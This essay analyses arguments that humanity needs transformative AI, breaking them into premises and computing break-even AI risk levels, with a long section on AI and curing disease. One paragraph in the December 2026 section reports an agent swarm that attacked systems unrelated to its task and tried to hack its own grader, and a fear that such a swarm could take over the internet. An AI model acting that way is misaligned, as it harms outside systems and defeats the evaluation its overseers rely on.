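# Necessity Arguments for Building Transformative AI and How to Assess Them

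## What necessity arguments say and who makes them

Necessity arguments hold that catastrophe is likely unless people build transformative artificial intelligence (AI), or unless a particular country or company builds it first. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warn that if any group uses anything like today's techniques to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all cognitive tasks), everyone on Earth will die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

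Taken literally, the two warnings can both be true, in which case everyone dies whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares mean a disaster that ends humanity, while Bostrom means the deaths of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for another paper. Ordinary mortality is terrible, but unlike extinction it leaves children and grandchildren behind. Bostrom also notes that his opponents seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so part of the disagreement is about timing.

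### Basic terms

"Transformative" describes an effect and leaves open what sort of system produces it. Other terms describe ability. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as reading mammograms or forecasting electricity demand. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. They think AGI could have consequences as large as the Industrial Revolution's, though they note sceptics' argument that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change an economy. A very capable system could therefore exist for some time before it transformed the economy.

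Necessity arguments differ in how capable an AI system they require. Narrow AI is enough to improve forecasts of electricity demand, while Bostrom's hope of restoring old people to youthful health depends on superintelligence. The successes of narrow AI therefore do not show that humanity needs superintelligence.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, raises a related objection. It argues that intelligence varies along many dimensions, so superhuman ability in one does not guarantee ability in another, and that enthusiasts rarely explain how a superintelligence would resolve poverty or global warming. The chapter also expresses doubt that fluency in language would carry over into scientific creativity. That doubt has held up poorly, since AI has now proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. The demand for an explanation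 holds up better, because a plan to cut emissions, unlike a correct proof, still needs governments and industries to carry it out.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers or users intended. Loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue unintended goals and people can no longer correct or stop them. Developers can often retrain a misaligned system or switch it off, so misalignment alone need not end in disaster. Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, expect that misalignment in superhuman AI would end in disaster. They regard loss of control as the default outcome, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

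### Benefit, inevitability and necessity

Many arguments that sound like necessity arguments claim only that AI would do a great deal of good. For example, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Even if he is right, this does not show that advanced AI is necessary for those cures, because researchers might find them without it, later or by other means.

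Amodei's own family history illustrates the gap. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Both advances happened without advanced AI. Defenders of rapid development can fairly cite his father's death to show how much harm a delay of a few years can do. But to show that advanced AI is necessary, they must also show that without it the deaths will continue on a catastrophic scale, and that no other route would prevent them.

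A different claim is that powerful AI is inevitable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or arguably from when it learned to control fire. He argued that if one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

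The claim that transformative AI is inevitable is a forecast, and it gives no reason to think that people would be worse off without the technology. Another pandemic may well be inevitable, but that does not mean people need one. If somebody is certain to build AI, then arguments about what would happen if nobody did are irrelevant. The forecast can, however, support a claim about who should build it. If others will build AI regardless, and would build it less safely or use it for worse ends, then a more careful party has a reason to take part. But evidence that others will go ahead does not establish that they would do worse, or that joining them would improve matters.

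The forecast is also open to dispute. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes market incentives. Amodei's own position has also moved. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" and saw a path only to a slight moderation, in which democracies would deny chips to authoritarian states and use the resulting lead to proceed more carefully. By September he was urging the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. The two statements can be reconciled, since he never proposed a halt. But because his view of how much slowing is possible changed this much in eight months, the limit probably depends more on political will than on the technology.

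Developers often make the three claims without separating them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons in one sentence for continuing to build transformative AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. Only the first has the form of a necessity argument. The second would be just as true if AI were merely very useful, and the third answers an objection.

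OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is harder to classify. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The reasons they list just before that are mostly benefits, such as faster science, new businesses and treatments for disease, but they also include national security and cyber defence. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, a line quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. So by "imperative" they do not mean that humanity must have superintelligence even if it loses that control. A quick way to tell strong enthusiasm from a claim of necessity is to ask whether the speaker could accept a world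 in which nobody ever builds the technology.

### Six families of argument

With those claims set apart, the necessity arguments proper sort by the catastrophe that advanced AI would supposedly prevent.

| Family | What its holders fear without advanced AI, or without building it themselves | A named holder | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and ageing | People now alive die within a few decades | Bostrom | Humanity needs it |
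| Climate | The world misses its climate goals and has no adequate remedy | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Humanity needs it |
| Stagnation | Economies stop advancing | Peter Thiel, technology investor | Humanity needs it |
| Other global dangers | War, new bioweapons and other technologies threaten civilisation | Bostrom | Humanity needs it |
| A rival state | A hostile power gets there first and dominates | The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | We must build it because others will |
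| A reckless competitor | Less careful companies build it without adequate safeguards | Amodei | We must build it because others will |

Proponents differ in how strongly they commit to the argument. Bostrom is the most explicit, denying that a risk-free baseline exists and expecting the background danger to grow as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. Thiel has described stagnation as the alternative to trying AI, which is a much weaker claim than predicting collapse.

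Asked about the energy that AI consumes, Schmidt said the world was not going to hit its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem, as TechSpot reported. Elsayed-Ali (2025) dates the remark to October 2024 and treats it as an echo of an essay published a month earlier, in which Altman looked forward to AI "fixing the climate". Altman described a benefit, while Schmidt added a pessimistic forecast of what happens otherwise, which gives his remark the form of a necessity argument. His argument depends mostly on that forecast, because the bet loses its appeal if governments can meet their goals by other means.

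The commission in the table, which advises the US Congress, invoked a rival state in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues describe this recommendation and argue against such a race. Proposals of this kind rest on the belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Companies also fear reckless competitors. Amodei maintains that Anthropic, by building carefully and drawing others towards its practices, can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence all the same, and that its example induces others to race too.

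The last column of the table matters because it affects how each argument can be answered. If the argument is that humanity needs the technology, it makes no difference who builds it, and a slow joint project of many governments would be enough if it arrived in time. A critic can defeat this argument by finding another remedy or by showing that AI would not supply one. If the argument is that others will build AI anyway, the danger is AI itself in the wrong hands. Someone can hold that view and still wish that nobody were able to build it. This second argument weakens if the others can credibly commit to holding back, but finding a cure for cancer some other way would not affect it.

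The two forms also have different implications for delay. If the catastrophe is death from disease, each year of delay means more deaths, whoever causes it. But a year's delay that both sides observe leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged, so it matters much less if the catastrophe is domination by a rival. Advocates who hold both views can switch between them when challenged. They can answer a proposal for a mutual slowdown by pointing to the people who are sick, and a proposal to build only narrow medical AI by pointing to competition with China. Neither reply is dishonest, but they need separate evidence.

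Some of the people making these arguments stand to profit from the conclusion. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September proposal, and he asks whether the industry should be permitted to police itself. This financial interest is a good reason to want outside evidence for executives' claims that they are indispensable, but it doesn't refute their arguments. It also hardly applies to Bostrom, who doesn't run an AI company.

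### The debate in December 2026

The arguments now concern systems far more capable than those of a year ago. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for a century and a half. Amodei says that progress accelerated drastically from roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt. Similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and Amodei fears that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Several developers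 who insist that building must continue have therefore begun to ask for a slower pace. Altman backed the idea in September and accepted that it would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It is uncertain how far developers have slowed down in practice. Earlier in November, a monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

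## How to break a necessity argument into premises that can be tested

The arguments that humanity needs transformative AI have the same structure whether the feared catastrophe is disease, climate breakdown or economic decline. Written out in full, each has four premises:

1. Baseline: without advanced AI, the catastrophe is likely by a given date.
2. Remedy: advanced AI would prevent it, and in time.
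3. No substitute: nothing less would prevent it, including narrow AI, slower AI development, policy and other technology.
4. Net safety: building advanced AI adds less risk than it removes.

People who argue this way often leave out some of the premises. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that reconstructs arguments about AI risk as chains of premises, found six chains from five speakers in which superintelligent AI rescues humanity from existential threats. The chains start from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. They add that AI can help people solve problems they can't solve now, and conclude that AI is more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it. That conclusion is about net safety, but no step estimates the risk from AI, considers another remedy or gives a date. The speakers may have said more than the condensed version includes.

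International law has a similar test for governments that break an obligation and plead necessity. Article 25 of the rules on state responsibility, which the United Nations has published with a commentary, allows the plea only if the act was the sole way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of other states or of the international community. Nobody needs this legal defence to build AI, but the cases behind the article, which go back to 1832, show how claims of necessity tend to fail.

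### What evidence bears on each premise

Forecasts with specific dates, trends and projections of current policy are evidence for or against the baseline premise. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, uses "business as usual" for the outcome expected without a proposal and requires officials to keep it as a benchmark throughout. Business as usual includes the medical research and the power stations already under way. The legal test also requires that the peril be established objectively. When the Ottoman government pleaded financial distress for paying a debt to Russia late, the arbitrators accepted the principle but found that paying six million francs would hardly have endangered the empire.

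In a dispute over a dam project that Hungary had abandoned, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Death from ageing easily meets that standard, but economic stagnation does not.

To test the remedy premise, it helps to find out what is holding up a solution now. AI now has a strong scientific record, which is good evidence for the premise if the obstacle is a lack of scientific knowledge. That record matters much less if the obstacle is that people with opposed interests cannot agree. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* puts climate change and poverty in the second category, because solving them means persuading many parties to act against their short-term interest.

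The chapter also raises a dilemma about timing. A system able to solve any soluble problem might need so much computation that its answer would come too late, while a more limited system might lack the ability the problem requires. Mathematics has largely escaped this dilemma because limited systems turned out to be enough. In medicine, treatments must also pass clinical trials and then spread around the world, which is why even Bostrom doubts that breakthroughs from systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly.

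Only a search for alternatives can support the claim that there is no substitute. The UK government tells its officials to begin with a wide range of options so that they do not overlook better ones. Under the stricter United Nations commentary, a plea of necessity fails if other lawful means exist, including cooperation with other states, even if they cost more or are less convenient. Britain bombed the stranded oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 after other attempts to deal with the spill had failed, and no government protested.

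That standard is probably too strict for ordinary policy, where a remedy costing ten times as much may be a bad choice. But an advocate who rejects a substitute because of its price is arguing about cost, and should not use the word "necessary".

Advocates often concede that alternatives exist but deny that governments will use them, as Schmidt did with climate goals. It is fair to count only what people would really do, but the same standard then has to apply to any plan for advanced AI that depends on those governments.

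The evidence on net safety is the weakest. Safety tests and incidents give some indication of how AI systems misbehave, but the overall chance of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several estimates. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said 20% in 2023. In a survey that year of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are not all of the same thing, so averaging them would be a mistake. But anyone who makes a necessity argument without considering AI risk leaves out something that many AI researchers take seriously.

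Some people argue that existential risk from AI needs little special attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one such argument in numbered premises. They hold that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, so reducing that frailty would reduce the danger, and that people have good reason to reduce it anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of AI takeover. The paper calls this last step open to debate, which is right because a measure can reduce a risk and still leave far too much of it.

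### The break-even level of AI risk

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let *b* be the baseline risk, *e* the share of it that advanced AI would remove, *a* the share that the best alternative would remove, and *r* the risk that building advanced AI itself causes a catastrophe. If people build it, they avoid catastrophe only by surviving both the AI risk and what remains of the baseline risk. If they choose the alternative, they face only what the alternative leaves. Building therefore improves the odds only if

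(1 − r)(1 − b(1 − e)) > 1 − b(1 − a)

Rearranged, this means that *r* must be below b(e − a) / (1 − b(1 − e)).

Suppose the baseline risk is 5% and advanced AI would remove 80% of it, leaving 1%. With no alternative, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95% without AI and 99% × (1 − *r*) with it, so *r* must be below about 4.0% for AI to improve that chance. If an alternative would remove 40% of the baseline risk, the chance without AI rises to 97%, and *r* must be below about 2.0%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

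When *b* is small, the break-even level is close to *b* multiplied by the difference between *e* and *a*, which is how much better AI would do than the best alternative. If AI would do no better, this argument justifies no AI risk. The break-even level can never exceed *b*, so someone who puts the baseline risk at 5% cannot use this argument to justify a 10% AI risk, however good a remedy AI would be.

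All this assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad. If the AI catastrophe is *k* times as bad as the other, we have to compare expected harms, and *r* must be below b(e − a) / (k − b(1 − e)). Extinction, for example, would kill ten times as many people as a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, even before counting the generations who would never live. With *k* at 10, the 4.0% limit falls to 0.4% and the 2.0% limit to 0.2%. If the AI catastrophe were only half as bad as the one it would prevent, the limits would roughly double.

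| Baseline risk | Highest acceptable AI risk, no alternative | With an alternative that removes 40% | No alternative, AI catastrophe ten times as bad | Alternative removes 40%, AI catastrophe ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

*Advanced AI removes 80% of the baseline risk in every row.*

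The calculation also works backwards. For someone who accepts a 10% AI risk, the bottom of Amodei's range, the argument holds only if the baseline risk is above about 12% with no alternative, or above about 24% with an alternative that would remove 40% of the baseline risk. The UK government calls break-even points of this kind "switching values". They are useful when nobody knows the true figures, because people who disagree about the exact baseline risk may still agree on whether it is above or below 24%.

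Proponents can reasonably reply to a low baseline figure that advanced AI might help with several dangers at once, in which case *b* should be the chance that at least one of them occurs. An alternative that deals with only one danger then removes a smaller share of the total, so the fair comparison is with a package of alternatives. Bostrom's disease argument does not fit this calculation well, since nearly everyone alive will die without a remedy. He compares life expectancies instead and gets far higher limits.

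Planners also tend to be too optimistic. The UK government regards this bias as proven and tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefit. In the example with an alternative, cutting *e* from 80% to 60% lowers the break-even level from 2.0% to 1.0%. Critics should apply the same correction to their own remedies. Cutting *a* from 40% to 20%, with *e* still at 80%, raises the level from 2.0% to 3.0%.

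### Four conclusions that people draw

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that building advanced AI would lower the chance of catastrophe. The conclusion that people should build it needs a further premise, that nothing else outweighs this gain. Mass unemployment or a loss of political freedom might fall short of a catastrophe and still count heavily against building. Consent also matters, because the danger would fall on billions of people who have no say in the decision.

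The conclusion that people should build transformative AI now needs the premise that the harm done during a delay would outweigh the safety gained. Suppose the 5% baseline risk is spread evenly over a century and building today carries a 3% AI risk. Waiting ten years would then be worthwhile if it brought the AI risk below about 2.6%. A ten-year delay adds fairly little expected harm if the argument concerns a catastrophe that might never happen, but much more if it concerns deaths that occur every day.

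The claim that developers should build as fast as possible is stronger still. It assumes that every increase in speed, up to the maximum, is worth the resulting loss of safety. On the same figures, finishing a year sooner justifies only about 0.04 percentage points of extra AI risk, or one chance in 2,500. Skipping a month of testing could easily add more risk than that. Bostrom, who often favours moving quickly towards AGI, expects that a short pause before full deployment would often be worthwhile.

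The argument "we should build it ourselves" requires a premise about what other people will do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race to superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him. To justify taking part, he also needs the premise that his doing so makes the outcome better. Suppose a rival's project would carry a 10% AI risk, and joining in would bring the total AI risk to 6%. If AI risk is all that matters, joining helps only if the rival is more than 60% likely to go ahead when others hold back. If joining makes everyone hurry, the total risk may not fall.

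Under Article 25, a state cannot plead necessity if it substantially contributed to its predicament, and the International Court of Justice held this against Hungary in the dam case. A company is in a similar position if it helped start a race and now cites that race as its reason for competing. The parallel is limited because the law is deciding whether to excuse someone, whereas a danger can be just as real when the person warning of it helped cause it.

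### Common faults in necessity arguments

The most common fault is probably to compare advanced AI with doing nothing. Advocates who do this credit AI with an entire improvement, even if part of it would have happened anyway. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) gives a small example from Google's 2025 environmental report. Google said that rooftop solar installations assisted by its AI mapping tool would help its partners cut emissions by six million tonnes. According to the footnotes, this is the total saving from the panels, with no estimate of how many people would have installed them without the tool. Google worded the claim carefully, but a hasty reader could easily attribute all six million tonnes to AI.

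Another fault is to use the successes of narrow AI to justify requests for money, electricity or freedom from regulation to build transformative AI. Joshi sorted 154 claims of climate benefit from eight sources, including company reports and the International Energy Agency. Of these, 150 concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as forecasting models and image recognition, and only four concerned general-purpose chatbots and similar consumer tools. He quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who compares the confusion to justifying a rocket by the benefits of a bicycle. Joshi collected the claims in September and October 2025. They show that the climate case for general AI had relied mostly on evidence from narrow AI, but they cannot show what today's far more capable systems could do for the climate.

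If a forecast of catastrophe has no date, no year could ever prove it wrong. A risk also needs a stated period, because 5% a century is a modest danger, while 5% a year adds up to more than 99% over a century. Bostrom gives an explicit yearly rate for ordinary mortality, but when he introduces the other threats to humanity, he refers only to "some level of ongoing existential risk".

Some arguments leave out AI risk, usually by describing only what a well-behaved superintelligence would do. This amounts to setting *r* to zero, which makes any advantage over the alternatives, however slight, a sufficient reason to build. An advocate may believe the risk is negligible, but that claim needs its own evidence.

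Finally, some claims are so flexible that no evidence could count against them. For example, an advocate might treat a discovery by an AI system as proof that the technology will save us, and a failure as proof that we need a more powerful system. Definitions can also make a claim untestable. Someone who defines superintelligence as a system that can solve any solvable problem makes the remedy premise nearly true by definition, without showing whether anyone can build such a system in time. A good test is to ask the advocate to name in advance a result that would lower their estimate of *e* or *b*.

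### Faults on the critics' side

Critics also make mistakes, and the most serious is treating the baseline as safe. Several writers have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a sensible person declines to play. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where refusing the operation is also dangerous. His analogy assumes a lot, including that the surgeon can cure the disease. But a critic who objects that no one should accept a 10% chance of annihilation still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence isn't built.

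A related mistake is to treat the alternative as risk-free. Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire, such as driving the work towards less scrupulous developers or creating an enforcement system that slides into totalitarianism. If the alternative in the worked example carried its own 1% risk of catastrophe, the acceptable AI risk would rise from 2.0% to 3.0%.

Critics also sometimes treat a lack of evidence as evidence of the opposite. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* fairly asks for extraordinary evidence that superintelligence would solve humanity's largest problems. It then concludes that the benefits will "almost certainly" come too late to help anyone much. A lack of proof that superintelligence would solve these problems does not establish such a confident forecast.

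It is also a mistake to dismiss a claim because its author profits from it, or to dismiss critics because they have a cause. Climate campaign groups funded Joshi's report, but readers can still judge it on its merits because he published all the claims he sorted. The International Court of Justice treated interested parties sensibly in the dam case when it said that a state may plead necessity but is not the sole judge of whether its plea succeeds.

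## The claim that advanced AI is needed to end disease and ageing

The baseline premise is hardly in doubt for disease and ageing, since Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year. The open questions are whether advanced AI would provide a remedy in time and whether something less than advanced AI would be enough.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could lead to rejuvenation treatments that keep everyone's yearly risk of death near that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years, which is why he would accept a very high level of AI risk. A cure for cancer would add far less to life expectancy, because cancer causes about a sixth of all deaths (more than 188,000 a week, according to the AI publication Transformer) and the people it saved would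 still grow old.

The best-known forecast about disease comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that he counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI and set different goals for different diseases.

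His 2026 forecasts, including the five-to-ten-year one for most major diseases, are blunter. On 10 November, in a video for investors in Anthropic's share sale, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. His forecasts are consistent if he thinks powerful AI is now here or very close, but an investor who saw only the video would not learn that they depend on powerful AI arriving first.

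The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew a moral conclusion from this kind of promise in a 2023 manifesto, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the resulting deaths a form of murder. Fortune (2023) asked in reply about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. Pacing frontier AI would now have that effect, because it would slow the same general systems that Amodei expects to produce the cures. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the AI industry, calls Andreessen's idea the "invisible graveyard" argument and accepts that it would have great force if AI could cure cancer.

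### The doctors' objections

Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, responded to the investor video by saying that nobody could cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). The cardiologist Eric Topol had already objected that there was no precedent for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years. But Topol researches medical uses of AI and considers himself a "superfan" of Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Hassabis has said that AI might help to cure all disease within a decade or so.

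Other critics object to the word "cure". Catherine Young, a senior fellow at Harvard's school of public health, notes that cancer is more than 200 diseases with different causes and mechanisms (quoted in Huffington, 2026, *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*). The AI critic Gary Marcus makes the same point and calls the timetable for mental illness "absolute fantasy". Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, reports that the head of one of the largest drug companies is also sceptical. Longworth (2026), in *Will AI cure cancer?*, answers "probably not", but thinks AI could change how doctors fight the disease. She was reporting on a November conference where cancer specialists discussed early detection, drug discovery and the obstacles to turning either into better care.

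AI has done unprecedented things in mathematics this year, which somewhat weakens Topol's appeal to precedent. But a computer can check a proof, whereas finding out whether a drug works requires testing it in patients. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform a great deal, is sceptical about its use in cancer research. Piper argues that language models do well at tasks with verifiable answers, which much of cancer research lacks.

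### From a candidate drug to a treated patient

A new drug usually takes 12 to 15 years from initial research to approval, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Researchers first find a biological target, such as a protein involved in the disease, then design a molecule that acts on it and test the molecule in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check safety and dosage in a small group of people, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in many more people. Finally, a regulator reviews the results. The human stages take a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs, and only 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval.

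| Stage | Typical time or odds | What AI can speed up | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, design and animal tests | Roughly 4 to 7 years | Choosing targets, designing molecules, planning experiments | Growth of cells and animals |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 win approval | Matching patients to trials, choosing doses | Recruitment, and time for side effects to appear |
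| Phase 3 | About 58% of trials succeed | Choosing sites, monitoring, writing reports | Time until patients relapse, recover or die |
| Review by the US regulator | 9.9 months | Drafting and checking documents | Judgement of safety and benefit |

AI has already shortened the stage of drug development before human trials. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used it to find a target for a lung disease and nominate a molecule in 18 months, and Exscientia got an AI-designed molecule into human trials in under a year. Even if AI eliminated that stage, a drug that entered its first human trial today and moved at the median pace would not reach patients until early 2035. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%, and a 20% cut would bring the date forward to mid-2033.

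Amodei's ten-year deadline falls in late 2036. At the median pace, drugs to cure most major diseases by then must enter human trials by about mid-2028, and nearly all of them must work. Meeting the deadline may be possible for any one disease, but it is close to impossible for the whole list.

Drug development has also become more expensive despite better tools for its early stages. Since 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold. Over part of that period, the cost of reading a human genome fell from roughly $3 billion to a few hundred dollars. OpenAI sees the decline in approvals per dollar as a reason to use AI, which can connect specialisms that no single researcher could master. That is plausible, and it gives proponents a good answer to anyone who assumes that medicine will keep improving at its old rate without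 help. But the record also shows that large gains in the laboratory can fail to reach patients.

Biology also limits what an AI system can learn. In 2021 Google DeepMind used AlphaFold, a narrow AI system, to predict the shape of every human protein. Researchers had spent about 50 years working out half of them by hand. AlphaFold learned from a large, clean archive of known shapes. Transformer points out that cancer research has no such archive, and that scientists can't watch a tumour cell evolve in detail because measuring its contents kills it. A more intelligent system could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but somebody would still have to run them.

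### Whether better drugs would mean faster trials

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei replied that AI would design better drugs and trials might then take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is the bone disease osteoporosis. An unusually good rat model helps companies choose promising drugs for it, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed. But fractures are infrequent, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage trials.

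The osteoporosis case shows that good candidates don't guarantee quick trials, but Amodei has a stronger reply than Teslo allows. At a success rate of 7.9%, companies need about 13 candidates for each approved drug, and if they test them one after another, the failures take years. Raising the success rate would bring forward the first effective treatment for many diseases, even if each trial took as long as before. Very effective drugs also need smaller trials, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to demonstrate it. Teslo acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, though she regards this as an exception.

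In 2020, Covid-19 vaccines went from first human trials to authorisation in less than a year. So many people were catching the disease that researchers could count enough infections to test the vaccines within months. Trials of treatments to prevent fractures or Alzheimer's could not gather enough cases that quickly. Ageing is the hardest case, because researchers might have to follow large numbers of people for decades to prove that a treatment extends life.

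Such a long wait weakens Amodei's timetable much more than Bostrom's argument. If rejuvenation treatments took 20 years to test, a person with 40 years left could still benefit, although about 1.2 billion people would die during those years.

Surrogate endpoints can shorten the wait. These are early measurements that predict the outcome patients care about, such as bone density in place of fractures. The US regulator accepts short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, against roughly half for solid tumours, and private companies have invested more than twice as much in blood cancers. AI could help find new surrogates, but researchers needed 12 years to get bone density accepted, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than a lack of scientific ability.

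Amodei also wants regulators to change, and in June he suggested that agencies should approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Teslo would instead make early human trials quicker to start. In Australia, most such trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and industry leaders told her that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States. Governments could adopt her reform without waiting for superintelligence, and it would help medicine whether or not AI improves.

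### AI-designed drugs in patients

The clinical record of AI-designed drugs is promising but limited. By late 2023, AI-focused companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into human trials. By mid-2025 none had passed phase 3, and in August 2026 Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market.

One of the best results so far comes from Insilico's lung drug, rentosertib. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a phase 2a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, so patients normally lose lung capacity. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and 12 weeks is too short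 to show whether anyone lives longer. The trial is good evidence that AI can help find a drug worth testing further, but very weak evidence that AI will cure most diseases by 2036.

Enthusiasts sometimes overstate AI's contribution to medicine. When Moderna's cancer vaccine made headlines in August 2026, some people in the technology industry credited AI with discovering it. Its developers had used machine learning, but clinical trials began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

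### What could be done without advanced AI

AI leaders have very different systems in mind when they talk about curing cancer. Demsas observes that Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold, while Amodei relies on models that train better models until one can solve almost anything. Only Amodei's approach requires advanced AI.

The best trial evidence for narrow AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, a system scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most scans while two read the most suspicious. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim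 results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

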